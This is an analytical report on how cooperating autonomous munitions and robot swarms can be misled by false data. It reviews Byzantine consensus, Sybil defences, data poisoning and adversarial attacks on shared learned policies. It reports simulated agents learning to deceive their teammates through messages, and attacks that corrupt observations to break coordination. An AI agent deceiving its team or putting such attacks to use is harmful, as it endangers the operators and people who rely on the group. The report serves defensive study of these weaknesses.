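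SABER was planned to last 24 months. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes four months of planning followed by nine months of exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. Military and Aerospace Electronics reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

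DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Kitware's contract runs into 2028, so the most useful results may not come soon. They may also be of little use for understanding cooperation, because DARPA's announcement does not mention links between munitions. For example, a red team could show that it can deceive one drone's camera without showing what happens when that drone reports to five others.

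### Small errors at the wrong moment

Imani and Lan (2026) examine that gap in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They argue that an attacker could break up a team of machines without causing a visible fault in any of them.

Designers of decentralised teams usually expect errors to be random and unrelated, so that they tend to cancel out. They therefore write software that tolerates small disagreements between members. An enemy's errors are deliberate and related. Imani and Lan expect attackers to use AI to choose small falsehoods that each look plausible, and to time them for when the team is replanning or handing over a task. The software then tolerates these falsehoods as if they were ordinary errors.

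In the survey example, which score an error changes matters more than the size of the error. The plan stays the same if false sensor data raise B's estimate of its score for task 3 from 4 to 5.5. But if they raise its estimate for task 1 by the same amount, from 8 to 9.5, B outbids A and the true total drops to 16, as it did when B misjudged its own position. Random errors sometimes cause this loss, but an attacker who understands the auction can try to cause it every time.

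The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how often such an attack would succeed or how much an attacker would need to know. Its argument that machines which learn from experience may absorb false information and make their errors worse also applies poorly to munitions, because a munition that flies once with fixed software has little chance to learn. The short flight also leaves an attacker little time to observe the group and adapt. But a military may launch thousands of munitions with the same software, so an attacker can apply what they learn from one attack to the next.

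Imani and Lan conclude that engineers should test whether the team as a whole stays safe, not only whether each member works. The argument is convincing even without experiments, because every vehicle in the survey example bids correctly on the information it has, so testing each vehicle separately would reveal no fault.

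## Can the group decide correctly when some members send false data?

Authentication cannot stop a member with a valid key from sending false data. The other members must still reach a sound decision, usually by comparing several reports and outvoting or ignoring any that disagree with the rest. Since at least 1980, computer scientists have studied how many reliable members this requires. They call a member Byzantine if it may send any message, including different false data to different receivers. An enemy may have captured the member, or it may just have a broken sensor.

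### Why three members are not enough

The term comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Their 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem* imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on one plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The paper is about computer systems, and one of its examples is a missile defence system in which a faulty radar site gives different readings to different computers.

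A simple vote does not solve the problem. Suppose two of five generals favour attack, two favour retreat and the fifth is a traitor. The traitor tells the first two that he votes to attack and the other two that he votes to retreat. Each loyal general then counts a three-to-two majority for his own preference, so two attack and two retreat.

The loyal generals therefore need a way to ensure they all count the same votes. Lamport and colleagues reduced this to a smaller problem, in which a commander sends one order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

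A commander, A, sends orders to two lieutenants, B and C. A tells B to attack, but C tells B that A's order was to retreat. Either C is lying or A sent two different orders, and B receives the same messages in both cases. If C is lying, B must attack, because A is loyal and ordered it. Since B cannot tell the two cases apart, B has to attack whenever A says "attack". By the same reasoning, C has to retreat whenever A says "retreat". If A is a traitor, A can therefore order B to attack and C to retreat, and B will attack alone.

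A fourth general, D, solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what A said, and each then follows the majority of the three versions. If A is loyal and D lies, B has two true versions and one false one. If A is the traitor, the lieutenants are all honest, so they all have the same three versions and make the same choice.

In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to agree despite *f* liars, so it needs four members for one liar and seven for two. Six members cannot cope with two liars. If they could, three generals could each play the parts of two members. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the three would have solved the problem that B and C could not.

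Lamport and colleagues showed that generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of each other need as large a group to tolerate a given number of traitors as generals who must agree exactly. This matters for munitions that try to arrive together.

The method also takes many messages. If every message is sent separately, four members need nine messages to agree on one member's report. Seven members with two possible liars need 156, or 1,092 if all seven have something to report. A radio broadcast that reaches everyone reduces the number and makes it harder to tell different lies to different members. But munitions cannot rely on this if jamming prevents some of them from receiving a broadcast, or if directional antennas send each message to one neighbour at a time.

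### What signatures change

If the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, three are enough to cope with one traitor. B and C show each other the orders they received. If A sent them different orders, both lieutenants now have two conflicting orders signed by A, so they know that A is the traitor and follow a default such as "retreat". If C is the traitor, C cannot forge A's signature on a false order. With more rounds of messages, this works for any number of traitors.

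Each munition needs its own signing key for this. With one shared key, even the 3*f* + 1 guarantee fails, because it depends on receivers knowing who sent each message. A separate key for each pair of members restores that guarantee but does not improve on it, because C still cannot prove to B what A said.

Lamport and colleagues point out that, even with signatures, their solutions only ensure that every computer uses the same input, which may itself be meaningless. To catch a member that mistakes a decoy for a truck, other members have to look at the same object, and most of the members who look at it have to identify it correctly.

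### Averaging without the extremes

A group often has to agree on numbers, such as an arrival time or a target's position. In the simplest method, each member repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. A single member that never changes its value can eventually bring all the others to that value.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analysed a safer rule. The designers set F to the largest number of members they expect to send false data. Each member discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all the values on that side.

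Suppose survey vehicles are agreeing on how many minutes from now to meet, and F is 1. One vehicle has the value 10 and receives 9, 11, 12 and 100. The plain average of all five values is 28.4. The rule discards 9 and 100 and averages the rest, which gives 11.

The 9 was honest, so the rule wastes some good information, and it still leaves the liar some influence. If the liar sends 0 instead of 100, the vehicle discards 0 and 12, and its new value is 10. The liar can therefore choose any result between 10 and 11 in this round, and it can influence the next round too. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 members with one liar. With plain averaging, the liar could move the others outside the range of their original values, while the discard rule kept them inside it. But by repeating one value, the liar could still lead the group to any point within that range.

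A member that sends false data does little harm if it can only move the group's result between the honest members' values and those values are close together. But if the honest members have detected two trucks 500 metres apart and the software has merged them into one target, the false data could steer the group to an empty stretch of road between them.

The discard rule also does not suit auctions, because the highest bid wins. If the survey vehicles discarded the highest bid for task 1, they would remove a liar's 20, but if no one lied they would remove A's honest 9 and give the task to a worse vehicle. Munitions could use the rule to agree on where the targets are and then hold an auction, but each member's bid would still be an unchecked claim about itself.

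### Enough links in the right places

The discard rule can fail even when no member sends false data. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of eight members in two groups of four, where each member hears from everyone in its own group and two members of the other. If F is 2 and one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, every member discards the two values from the other group as extremes, so no member ever changes its value. This happens despite the network's many links because each member hears from too few members of the other group.

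Whether the discard rule works depends on the network's robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member that hears directly from *r* or more members outside that group. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the discard rule works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than F liars among its neighbours. For one liar, the network has to be 3-robust, which takes at least five members. If every member hears every other, a weaker condition is enough, and the minimum returns to 3F + 1, or four members for one liar.

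Intuition is a poor guide to results of this kind. Lamport and colleagues warned that they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022), which presents a computer-checked proof of the discard rule, reports several gaps in the original proof. The completed proof shows only that the members' values get closer and closer together. It sets no limit on how long they take to become close enough to act on.

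### Tests with robots

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) reports the largest experiment here with real machines. Up to 24 small wheeled robots drove around a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share that was white, which was 25 per cent. Up to nine of the robots always reported zero. A plain average of 15 accurate reports and nine zeros would be about 16 per cent, an error of more than 9 percentage points. With the token economy as a defence, the median error stayed below 2.2 points.

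The robots kept their reports in a blockchain, a shared record that each robot stored and none could secretly alter. To send an estimate, a robot had to deposit some digital tokens. A program on the blockchain rejected estimates too far from the group's current figure and refunded only the robots whose estimates it accepted, so robots that sent false estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

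This defence can fail when many members lie from the start. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated it with eight robots, half of which lied from the beginning. The liars pulled the estimate towards zero, and the program then rejected honest robots that joined later because their reports were too far from the false estimate. Liars that reported slightly less than the current estimate each time also got past the filter.

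Zakir and colleagues instead let robots vote to expel suspects, and required newcomers to send a set number of valid estimates before they could vote. In one simulation, a group of 12 honest robots received two new liars for every robot it expelled. When newcomers had to send ten estimates, the liars' share rose as high as 80 per cent but fell below 33 per cent after new ones stopped arriving. When newcomers had to send only one, the liars gained votes early, expelled honest robots and at times made up the whole group. Single runs with eight real robots followed a similar pattern. The method also expelled some honest robots by mistake, which would be a serious loss for a munition group that cannot replace them.

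A group can also physically check whether a member exists. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, by Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026), eight simulated drones explored buildings, forests and tunnels while one of them reported up to eight teammates that did not exist. With eight crude fakes and no defence, the honest drones left a quarter of the space unexplored on average, because they avoided areas the fakes had claimed or falsely mapped.

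The drones recovered almost all of that loss when they ignored any teammate that neither they nor at least two trusted witnesses had seen. Under this rule, exploration remained nearly complete even when two compromised drones worked together, but each honest drone's map typically contained 1,386 false cells, compared with about 60 without an attack. Mahesh and colleagues suspect that the two vouched for each other's fake teammates. They did not test a compromised drone that lies under its own name, which is the harder case for munitions with separate keys. The drones' cameras had a range of 6 metres, whereas munitions may fly kilometres apart.

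Stephanie Gil of Harvard and her colleagues look for fake members by examining the radio signal. For example, signals from several invented members that share one transmitter arrive from the same direction. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) notes that such passive methods need bulky equipment with several antennas, and proposes small reflecting tags instead. The evidence from each message is also noisy, so the guarantees are only probabilistic, as *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out.

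*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy, Gil and colleagues, 2025) shows how to act on such noisy evidence. Each message gets a trust score between 0 and 1, and the receiver subtracts 0.5 from each score and keeps a running total. If a neighbour's first three scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, the total is 0.1, then −0.1, then 0.1, so the receiver trusts the neighbour, stops trusting it and trusts it again. To limit the harm from early mistakes, each robot at first relies heavily on its own starting value and gives its neighbours more weight as the evidence grows. If the robots increase that weight slowly, the group gets closer to the right answer but takes longer.

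This method does not require a dense network or a limit on how many members send false data, provided that the scores are correct on average. Ballotta and colleagues tested it only in simulation, on convoys of vehicles with fake members. The method is also less suited to a captured munition that transmits from its own position under its own identity, because its signal may look normal.

### Why munitions are a harder case

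Laboratory robots can meet repeatedly, but munitions have little time and their numbers shrink. The Golden Horde tests used two, four and six bombs, and groups that small can tolerate few members that send false data.

| Members | Liars tolerated without signatures | Liars outvoted with signatures, if every member has seen the same object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
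| 10 | 3 | 4 |

Successful strikes also reduce the margin. After one munition in a group of four hits its target, the remaining three cannot guarantee agreement without signatures if one of them lies. Unexpected losses are worse, because the unsigned method counts every silent member as a fault, whether it has crashed or its link is jammed. A group of six with one member shot down, one jammed and one lying has three faults but can tolerate only one. The survivors could recount and start again as a smaller group, but they would first have to agree on who was left.

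The discard rule can still work when links change. In another simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine out of every ten steps, and the rule still worked, though more slowly. It needs the network to be robust enough at regular intervals, which designers can't guarantee when an enemy controls the jamming. The munitions can't easily check this themselves either, because no member has a current map of all the links. With such a map, a computer could test a group of six quickly, since there are only 301 ways to pick two non-overlapping subgroups from it.

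Time is a tighter constraint. Lamport and colleagues' methods need one more round of messages than the number of members that might send false data. They also require a known maximum message delay and closely matched clocks, because otherwise members cannot distinguish a late message from a missing one. If the maximum delay is half a second, tolerating two members that send false data takes three rounds, or 1.5 seconds, in which a missile at 250 metres per second travels 375 metres. That may be acceptable early in a flight but not in the last moments, and under jamming there may be no maximum delay.

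The blockchain methods are far slower. Strobel and colleagues' robots added a block to their record no more than once every 15 seconds, and Zakir and colleagues' robots normally checked for robots sending false data about every eight minutes. A loitering munition might have time for a few such checks, but a missile that flies for less than a minute would not.

The designers also have to choose F before launch, without knowing how many members the enemy will compromise. If F is 1 and the survey vehicle receives 9, 11, 100 and 100, it discards only one of the two false values, and its result is about 40. Setting F at 3 would remove both, but with the original values of 9, 11, 12 and 100, the vehicle would discard everything it received. The group cannot determine in flight which setting is right, because a member that sends false values within the honest range cannot be distinguished from an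 honest one.

### When most members are wrong

The most important assumption is that only a minority of members are faulty. Methods that appear to work without it depend on other conditions or guarantee less. Signed orders allow any number of traitors, but they guarantee only that the loyal members act alike, not that they act on true information. Ballotta and colleagues' method needs radio evidence that is right on average. Zakir and colleagues' robots recovered from a majority of liars only because most of the liars could not yet vote.

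A majority of members is unlikely to send false data at once if members fail independently. The unsigned method cannot tolerate three or more faulty members in a group of seven. If each munition has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance that three or more are faulty at once is about 0.4 per cent. If a single cause with a 5 per cent chance makes all seven faulty together, that chance rises to 5 per cent, about 13 times higher.

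Such common causes can affect munitions even if the enemy never breaks into the network. Suppose five munitions measure a quantity whose true value is 10. A decoy fools three of them into measuring 100, while the other two measure it correctly. With F set at 2, each deceived munition discards both correct reports as extremes and keeps its value of 100. The deceived three would also win a vote. A flaw in software that all five share could mislead every one of them, so that no report is correct.

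## What new weaknesses come from sharing a learned policy?

If the members all run the same learned policy, a flaw they all share is especially hard to rule out, because engineers can't find flaws by reading the neural network.

Public sources rarely show whether a munition in service uses a learned policy to cooperate. Golden Horde's bombs followed a playbook. Shield AI markets Hivemind as AI, and MBDA does the same with Orchestrike, but their public descriptions don't make clear whether a trained network divides the tasks. Evidence about the weaknesses of learned policies comes from games and simulations.

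### Training together and acting apart

Engineers usually train cooperative agents together in a simulator and then run them separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method, centralised training with decentralised execution, the dominant one for cooperative learning.

Suppose engineers train the three survey vehicles this way. The simulator holds the true position of every vehicle and flooded area, but each vehicle's policy receives only what its own sensors and radio would provide. A second network, the critic, receives all of the simulator's information and estimates how well the team is doing. If A and B drive to the same area, neither may be able to detect the duplication, but the critic's estimate falls and the training program makes that pair of choices less likely. The engineers remove the critic after training.

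Vehicle *i* chooses its action *a*ᵢ using only its own observation *o*ᵢ, while the critic estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) from the true state *s* and the actions of all vehicles.

Amato explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) that training can use any information, including facts that no agent will have during execution. This suits munitions, which can't practise in flight because each flies only once. But all of the team's experience then comes from simulation, where every teammate works properly and sends true messages unless the engineers arrange otherwise.

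Engineers often go further and give every agent the same network, which is called parameter sharing. Each agent's experience then improves that network, so learning is faster. According to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), this in effect multiplies the training data in each step by the number of matching agents. A simulated flight with six munitions would provide six times as much experience as a flight with one.

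Agents with the same network can still act differently because they observe different things, but when their observations match, they may choose the same task. For example, if A and B are parked side by side with equally full batteries, the network may send both to task 1. The usual remedy is to give each agent an identity number as an extra input. The network can then learn a rule such as having the lower-numbered agent take the nearer task.

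### Messages with no agreed meaning

In the auctions described earlier, programmers decided what each message meant. Agents can also learn what to send. The training program adjusts the sender's and receiver's networks together and keeps whatever messages raise the team's score. A learned message is often a vector, a list of numbers such as 0.8, −1.3 and 0.2. No programmer has made the second number stand for distance or a negative value mean "no target". The sender's network may mix several facts in one number or spread one fact over many.

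Learned messages are attractive for munitions because they can carry more useful information over a low-bandwidth link, but a receiver can't easily check whether they make sense. If a scripted message reports a truck moving at 900 kilometres per hour, a simple rule can reject it. The receiver can check that each number in a learned message is within its usual range, but a false message can pass that test.

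Researchers can sometimes work out what learned messages contain. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a separate network to turn messages back into maps of what the sender had observed. Training it required examples of the team's messages paired with the observations behind them. The network was noticeably less accurate on messages from an agent that had learned to mislead the others, which are the messages a defender would most need to read.

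Learned messages also make software updates harder. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, point out that two networks with the same design, training data and schedule can develop different internal codes. If an air force retrained its policy, munitions with the new version might not understand those with the old one, even with working radios and valid keys.

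### How a shared flaw changes the odds

A common-mode failure affects all members of a group at once because they share the same flaw. Suppose each of six munitions has a 0.1 chance of failing during an attack. If they fail independently, the chance that all six fail is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the only cause of failure is a flaw in their shared policy that is triggered with probability 0.1, the chance that all six fail is one in ten.

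Tests of single munitions would not reveal the difference, since each one fails a tenth of the time in both cases. The average number of failures per attack is also the same, at 0.6. The group with the shared flaw completes 90 per cent of its attacks without any failure, compared with 53 per cent for the other group. An operator could therefore see a long run of perfect results before the whole group failed.

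Even a small shared risk can account for nearly all the cases in which all six munitions fail together. If the shared flaw contributes one percentage point of each munition's 10 per cent risk, and the rest is independent, all six fail together in about one in 100 attacks. That is 10,000 times as often as if all the risk were independent.

These figures assume that a trigger affects every copy. In practice, six munitions view a decoy from different directions, so each copy receives a different image and the decoy may fool only some copies. But an enemy who has discovered a trigger will try to produce it in every attack, and the chance of failure could then be far higher than one in ten.

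Scripted software can have common-mode failures too, such as the loading mistake that affected both bombs in Golden Horde's first test. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports finding small sets of agents whose compromise did the most damage, in both rule-based and learned groups. But a flaw in a learned policy is harder to find and repair. Golden Horde's engineers could trace their fault to a particular step and correct it. In a neural network, the fault may lie in the combined effect of thousands of numbers, and retraining to remove it can change the network's behaviour in other situations.

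### Early attacks on learned communication

Blumenkamp and Prorok showed in 2020 that an agent can learn to mislead its teammates without any reward for lying. In one of their games, 16 simulated agents had to reach their own goals on a grid without blocking each other. The researchers then replaced one agent with a selfish one, which learned to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. The others' average score fell from 29.1 to 8.9. When the selfish agent could not send messages, their score was 28.0, so nearly all the harm came through communication.

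The team recovered to 27.1 after retraining with the selfish agent present. This suggests that much of the weakness came from training only with cooperative teammates. Munitions can't retrain during an attack, so their designers would have to anticipate the false messages.

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), Xue, Qiu and colleagues used trial and error to train an attacker that could not see inside a team's networks. In a game where three predators hunted prey, one malicious sender cut the team's score by 40 per cent, or by 33 per cent in a version that penalised failed catches. The success rate fell from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent in an easy traffic game, and from 94.9 to 88.8 per cent in a harder one. A trained filter that detected and repaired suspicious messages restored most of the performance. But when the attacker was retrained against the filter, the predators' scores fell by about 30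 and 20 per cent in the two versions of their game.

Tu and colleagues studied vehicles that combined their laser-scanner data to detect objects around them. All the vehicles used the same network and exchanged its internal data. With two vehicles, one of them hostile, the detection score fell from 82 to 8 out of 100, although the altered messages were very hard to distinguish from real ones. Random changes of the same size had no effect. With six vehicles, one hostile sender reduced the score only from 93 to 76, because the receiver had more genuine messages to combine.

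### What a recovered copy reveals

In those tests the attacker had access to the victim's neural network. When Tu and colleagues made the attacker train a substitute instead, the attack lowered the score with two vehicles only from 82 to 81. Adapting the substitute using intercepted messages lowered the score to 72.

| What the attacker had | Detection score with two vehicles |
|---|---|
| No attack | 82 |
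| A substitute network | 81 |
| A substitute adapted to intercepted messages | 72 |
| The victim's own network | 8 |

Tu and colleagues' results suggest why a recovered munition could be so valuable to an enemy, though they did not study captured weapons. If every munition carries the same policy, an enemy who extracts it from one wreck has the policy of all the others, even if each munition has its own key.

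An air force could respond by retraining the policy regularly, so that a stolen copy would soon be out of date. But if the munitions use learned messages, the air force would have to update every munition that might fly in the same group, including those already loaded on aircraft.

### An attacker who knows the whole network

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, tested how much harm an attacker can do by altering the messages to one agent at a time. Their attacker knew the whole network and could intercept and change messages in transit. They compared agents that sent each other their plain observations with agents that had learned to use four possible messages.

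In one of the five games, three agents moved to a location. Two had three predators catching six prey, each under different rules, and the other two had cars crossing junctions, with up to five cars in one and up to 20 in the other. The researchers attacked about a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the time steps. The table gives the worst average result from any attack in their main comparison.

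| Game and measure | Shared observations: no attack | Shared observations: worst attack | Four learned messages: no attack | Four learned messages: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, agents reaching the goal | 2.70 | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| Predators moving in four directions, prey caught | 4.68 | 4.02 | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Predators also moving diagonally, prey caught | 3.96 | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
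| Small traffic game, collisions | 0.01 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Large traffic game, collisions | 0.14 | 22.0 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The most striking result came from the large traffic game, where collisions rose from 0.14 to about 18 per game even when the attacker struck in only about half the steps. One misled car can block or hit many others, so an attack on one agent can harm the whole group.

The learned messages were much harder to disrupt than shared observations in four of the five games, so learned communication is not always more vulnerable. An attacker has few ways to change a message when only four are possible, but can alter many numbers in a shared observation. The receiver can also reject any message outside the small set, although it cannot check whether a permitted message is true. In the navigation game, the agents with learned messages performed worse to begin with and lost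 a larger share of their performance when disrupted.

Changing an agent's decision did not always hurt performance. In the large traffic game, one method changed the victim's action every time it attacked, yet collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.17 at most. In navigation, light attacks even raised the number of agents that reached the goal from 2.7 to about 2.9. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had not learned the game perfectly.

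The attacker in this study had large advantages, and the agents had no defences. For munitions, authentication would stop an outsider from altering messages in transit, so the results apply more directly to an attacker who has both a copy of the policy and a valid key, which a recovered munition might provide.

### An attacker who knows nothing about the policy

Keeping the policy secret does not stop every attack. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) considers attackers with no access to the policy, the agents' actions or the training simulator. These attackers disturbed the agents' observations but did not alter the messages between agents. One attacker could read the observations before changing them, while the other had to add disturbances without seeing them.

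Both attacks were meant to make the agents perceive the situation differently. If two agents have to catch an object together but detect it in different places, they will go to different places, even if neither error is large.

Andam and colleagues tested the attacks in 22 tasks with three to 27 agents: ten in which agents gathered food, six in a robot warehouse and six battles in the video game StarCraft. Scores fell very low in the food tasks that needed the closest cooperation. The attacker that could read observations often did as well as one that had learned to imitate the policy, and in two of the StarCraft battles it came close to an attacker with the policy itself. Its attack remained strong as long as it disturbed at least half the agents. It could be prepared with as few as 1,000 time steps of observations.

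The disturbances also caused delays. In one food task, the game lasted about 6 per cent longer under the smallest disturbance and 286 per cent longer under the largest. The agents might still finish a delayed task, but a glide bomb keeps losing height during any delay in deciding.

The study assumes that the attacker can disturb the agents' observations, which would be hard to do against munitions. Andam and colleagues compare their blind attacker to someone who spoofs satellite navigation. One transmitter could affect several munitions that way, but producing a chosen error in each one would be much harder. The result is still a reason not to rely on secrecy, because an enemy who has never recovered a munition may be able to break up the group by making its members disagree.

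### The case for one shared policy

The main argument for giving all members the same policy is that they coordinate well. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) credits shared networks with better cooperation, faster learning and easier expansion to larger teams. Its main reservation is that sharing can prevent members from taking on distinct roles. That matters less for identical munitions than for different robots.

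How much agents should share a policy depends on the task. *Prism* (2026) notes that in food-gathering and StarCraft games, members of a good team mostly behave alike, for example by all attacking the nearest enemy. But when researchers split control of one robot's body among several agents, such as one for the front legs and one for the hind legs, separate networks did better than a fully shared one.

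Testing is also simpler with one policy. Every simulated flight adds evidence about the network that all the munitions will carry, and a repair to that network reaches every munition that receives the update. If a group instead starts with three munitions running policy A and three running policy B, losses can leave any of 15 combinations of survivors, compared with six possible group sizes under a single policy. With three policies and two munitions on each, there are 26 combinations. Engineers would need to check that the survivors still cooperate in every combination.

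But a shared policy can also learn to cooperate badly. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 simulated agents on one network to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The more random experimentation the training included, the less the agents cooperated afterwards. Training remained stable, so an engineer who checked only for stability would have missed the problem.

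When Weng and Lee divided the agents among ten networks, experimentation did less harm, but cooperation was much lower from the start. Their study is therefore not strong evidence for either side. Its agents are also a poor model of munitions, which share one goal and gain nothing by betraying each other.

### The case for mixing policies

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) reports earlier findings that agents with different policies can explore more, cope better with disturbances and earn higher rewards. It also proves that the benefit depends on how the reward combines the agents' efforts.

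For example, suppose two survey vehicles can divide their time between two areas. Each area's score is the larger of the two vehicles' contributions, and the team's score is that of its worse area. If both vehicles split their time equally, the team scores 0.5. If each vehicle takes one area, the team scores 1. But if each area's score is instead the sum of the contributions, both plans score 1 and specialising brings no benefit.

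An attack on several targets is more like the first case, since a munition can't divide itself between two of them. This is a reason for the munitions to behave differently, but not necessarily to use different networks, because a shared network with identity numbers can also send each munition to its own target.

The stronger reason to mix policies is to avoid common-mode failure. The next table assumes six munitions divided equally among the policies. Each policy has an independent 0.1 chance of failing, and its failure affects every munition running that policy.

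| Number of policies | At least one munition fails | At least three fail | All six fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 47% | 1.6% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Using two policies instead of one makes total failure ten times rarer but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half the group. Two policies are therefore clearly better than one if a single hit is enough, but worse if the mission needs at least four. In that case, three policies are better than either one or two.

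The benefit will be smaller if the policies share weaknesses. Andam and colleagues note that the same disturbances often fool different policies trained for the same task. Two networks trained in the same simulator may also have the same gaps. If the simulator contained no inflatable tanks, for instance, neither will have learned to recognise one. Starting the training from different random numbers is therefore unlikely to be enough, and designers would need different training data, simulators or sensors.

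Some methods give each subgroup of agents its own shared network. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that measures how much agents differ and uses those differences to regroup them during training. This can balance fast learning against varied behaviour, but the grouping doesn't account for how likely agents are to fail together.

Separately trained networks also can't rely on learned messages to communicate with each other, because each may have learned a different code. A mixed group would need a fixed message format, with fields such as a target's type, position and margin of error. The receiver could then check the contents, but only if the designers included checks. In Standen and colleagues' tests, the agents that shared plain observations had no such checks and suffered the most collisions.

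A compromise that takes less work would be to vary only the software that recognises targets and keep one common rule for dividing the tasks. Engineers would still have only one allocation method to test, and a decoy would have to fool two or three differently trained recognisers to mislead the whole group.

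## Can robust behaviour be guaranteed?

Mixing policies makes it less likely that one flaw defeats a whole group, but it doesn't show how often the group will fail. A commander or regulator would want a promise that the group behaves acceptably even when messages are lost or false. Researchers can make such promises for small systems and narrow properties, but they use "guarantee" to mean at least four different things.

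### Four meanings of "guarantee"

The weakest kind of guarantee is a good score in simulation, where engineers attack the policy and report how well it performs. Relying on that score assumes that a real enemy will use similar attacks.

A statistical bound is a limit on how often the policy fails, stated with a level of confidence. If a group completes 3,000 random simulated flights without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one flight in 1,000, because a less reliable group would have had under a 5 per cent chance of completing them all. The bound assumes that the simulated flights are a fair sample of real ones, but an enemy can change what the group meets in real flights. If a pattern of decoys that makes the group fail turns up in one simulated flight in 100,000, the 3,000 flights will almost certainly miss it, and an enemy who discovers the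 pattern can use it every time.

A robustness certificate is a proof that one decision will not change under any disturbance within a stated limit. For example, a certificate might prove that a program would still label an image "truck" if someone altered every pixel by up to 1 per cent. The proof covers alterations that nobody has thought of, but only within the limit. It doesn't cover the program's other decisions or show that the object was a truck.

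The most ambitious guarantee is a proof about the whole system, for example that no two drones in a group will ever collide. The proof covers every sequence of events that a mathematical model allows, but it relies on the model matching the real drones, radios, weather and enemy.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training produces the first kind of guarantee. The training program attacks the agents while they learn, so the policies that cope best with the attacks earn the highest scores.

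Many earlier versions looked for disturbances that would lower the team's expected score. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked the cooperation itself. Before each simulated battle, their program splits the team at random into two groups. It then blanks out the parts of each member's observation that reveal most about the other group. It finds those parts by estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It also replaces some members' actions with the ones least connected to the other group's behaviour, often a retreat. It can make these replacements more often as the team improves.

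Lee and colleagues tested the method in six battles from the video game StarCraft II, with three to ten units on the team. They compared it with QMIX, a standard way of training cooperative agents, and with seven methods meant to make QMIX more robust. The table gives the percentage of battles won by a team of eight identical units when trained with four of these methods. "Small observation errors" are changes calculated to mislead one unit at a time, and the "wolfpack" attack corrupts one unit's actions, then those of the units that respond to it.

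| Training | No attack | Small observation errors | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 92.8 | 75.7 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Against small observation errors | 98.0 | 96.5 | 41.7 | 10.4 | 21.9 |
| Against wolfpack | 96.5 | 92.7 | 85.5 | 13.5 | 25.4 |
| Against interaction-breaking | 99.3 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 |

The second and third rows show the usual weakness of adversarial training. Each policy did well against the attack it was trained against but badly against the interaction-breaking attack. The new method generalised much better. The last column is the most relevant to munitions, since a group under fire will lose members.

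Its success had limits, though. When the eight units started with 20 per cent less health, the team won only 20 per cent of its battles, and a team of three with one unit missing won 25 per cent. In a harder version of the game, with random teams and starting positions, the policy won 49 per cent of battles under the interaction-breaking attack with one type of army and 33 per cent with another. The tests of the eight-unit team used the mildest setting of the action attack, which occurred about a quarter of the time. These agents coordinate by watching each other, so the results are better evidence about the effects of losing track of teammates than about the effects of receiving false messages from them.

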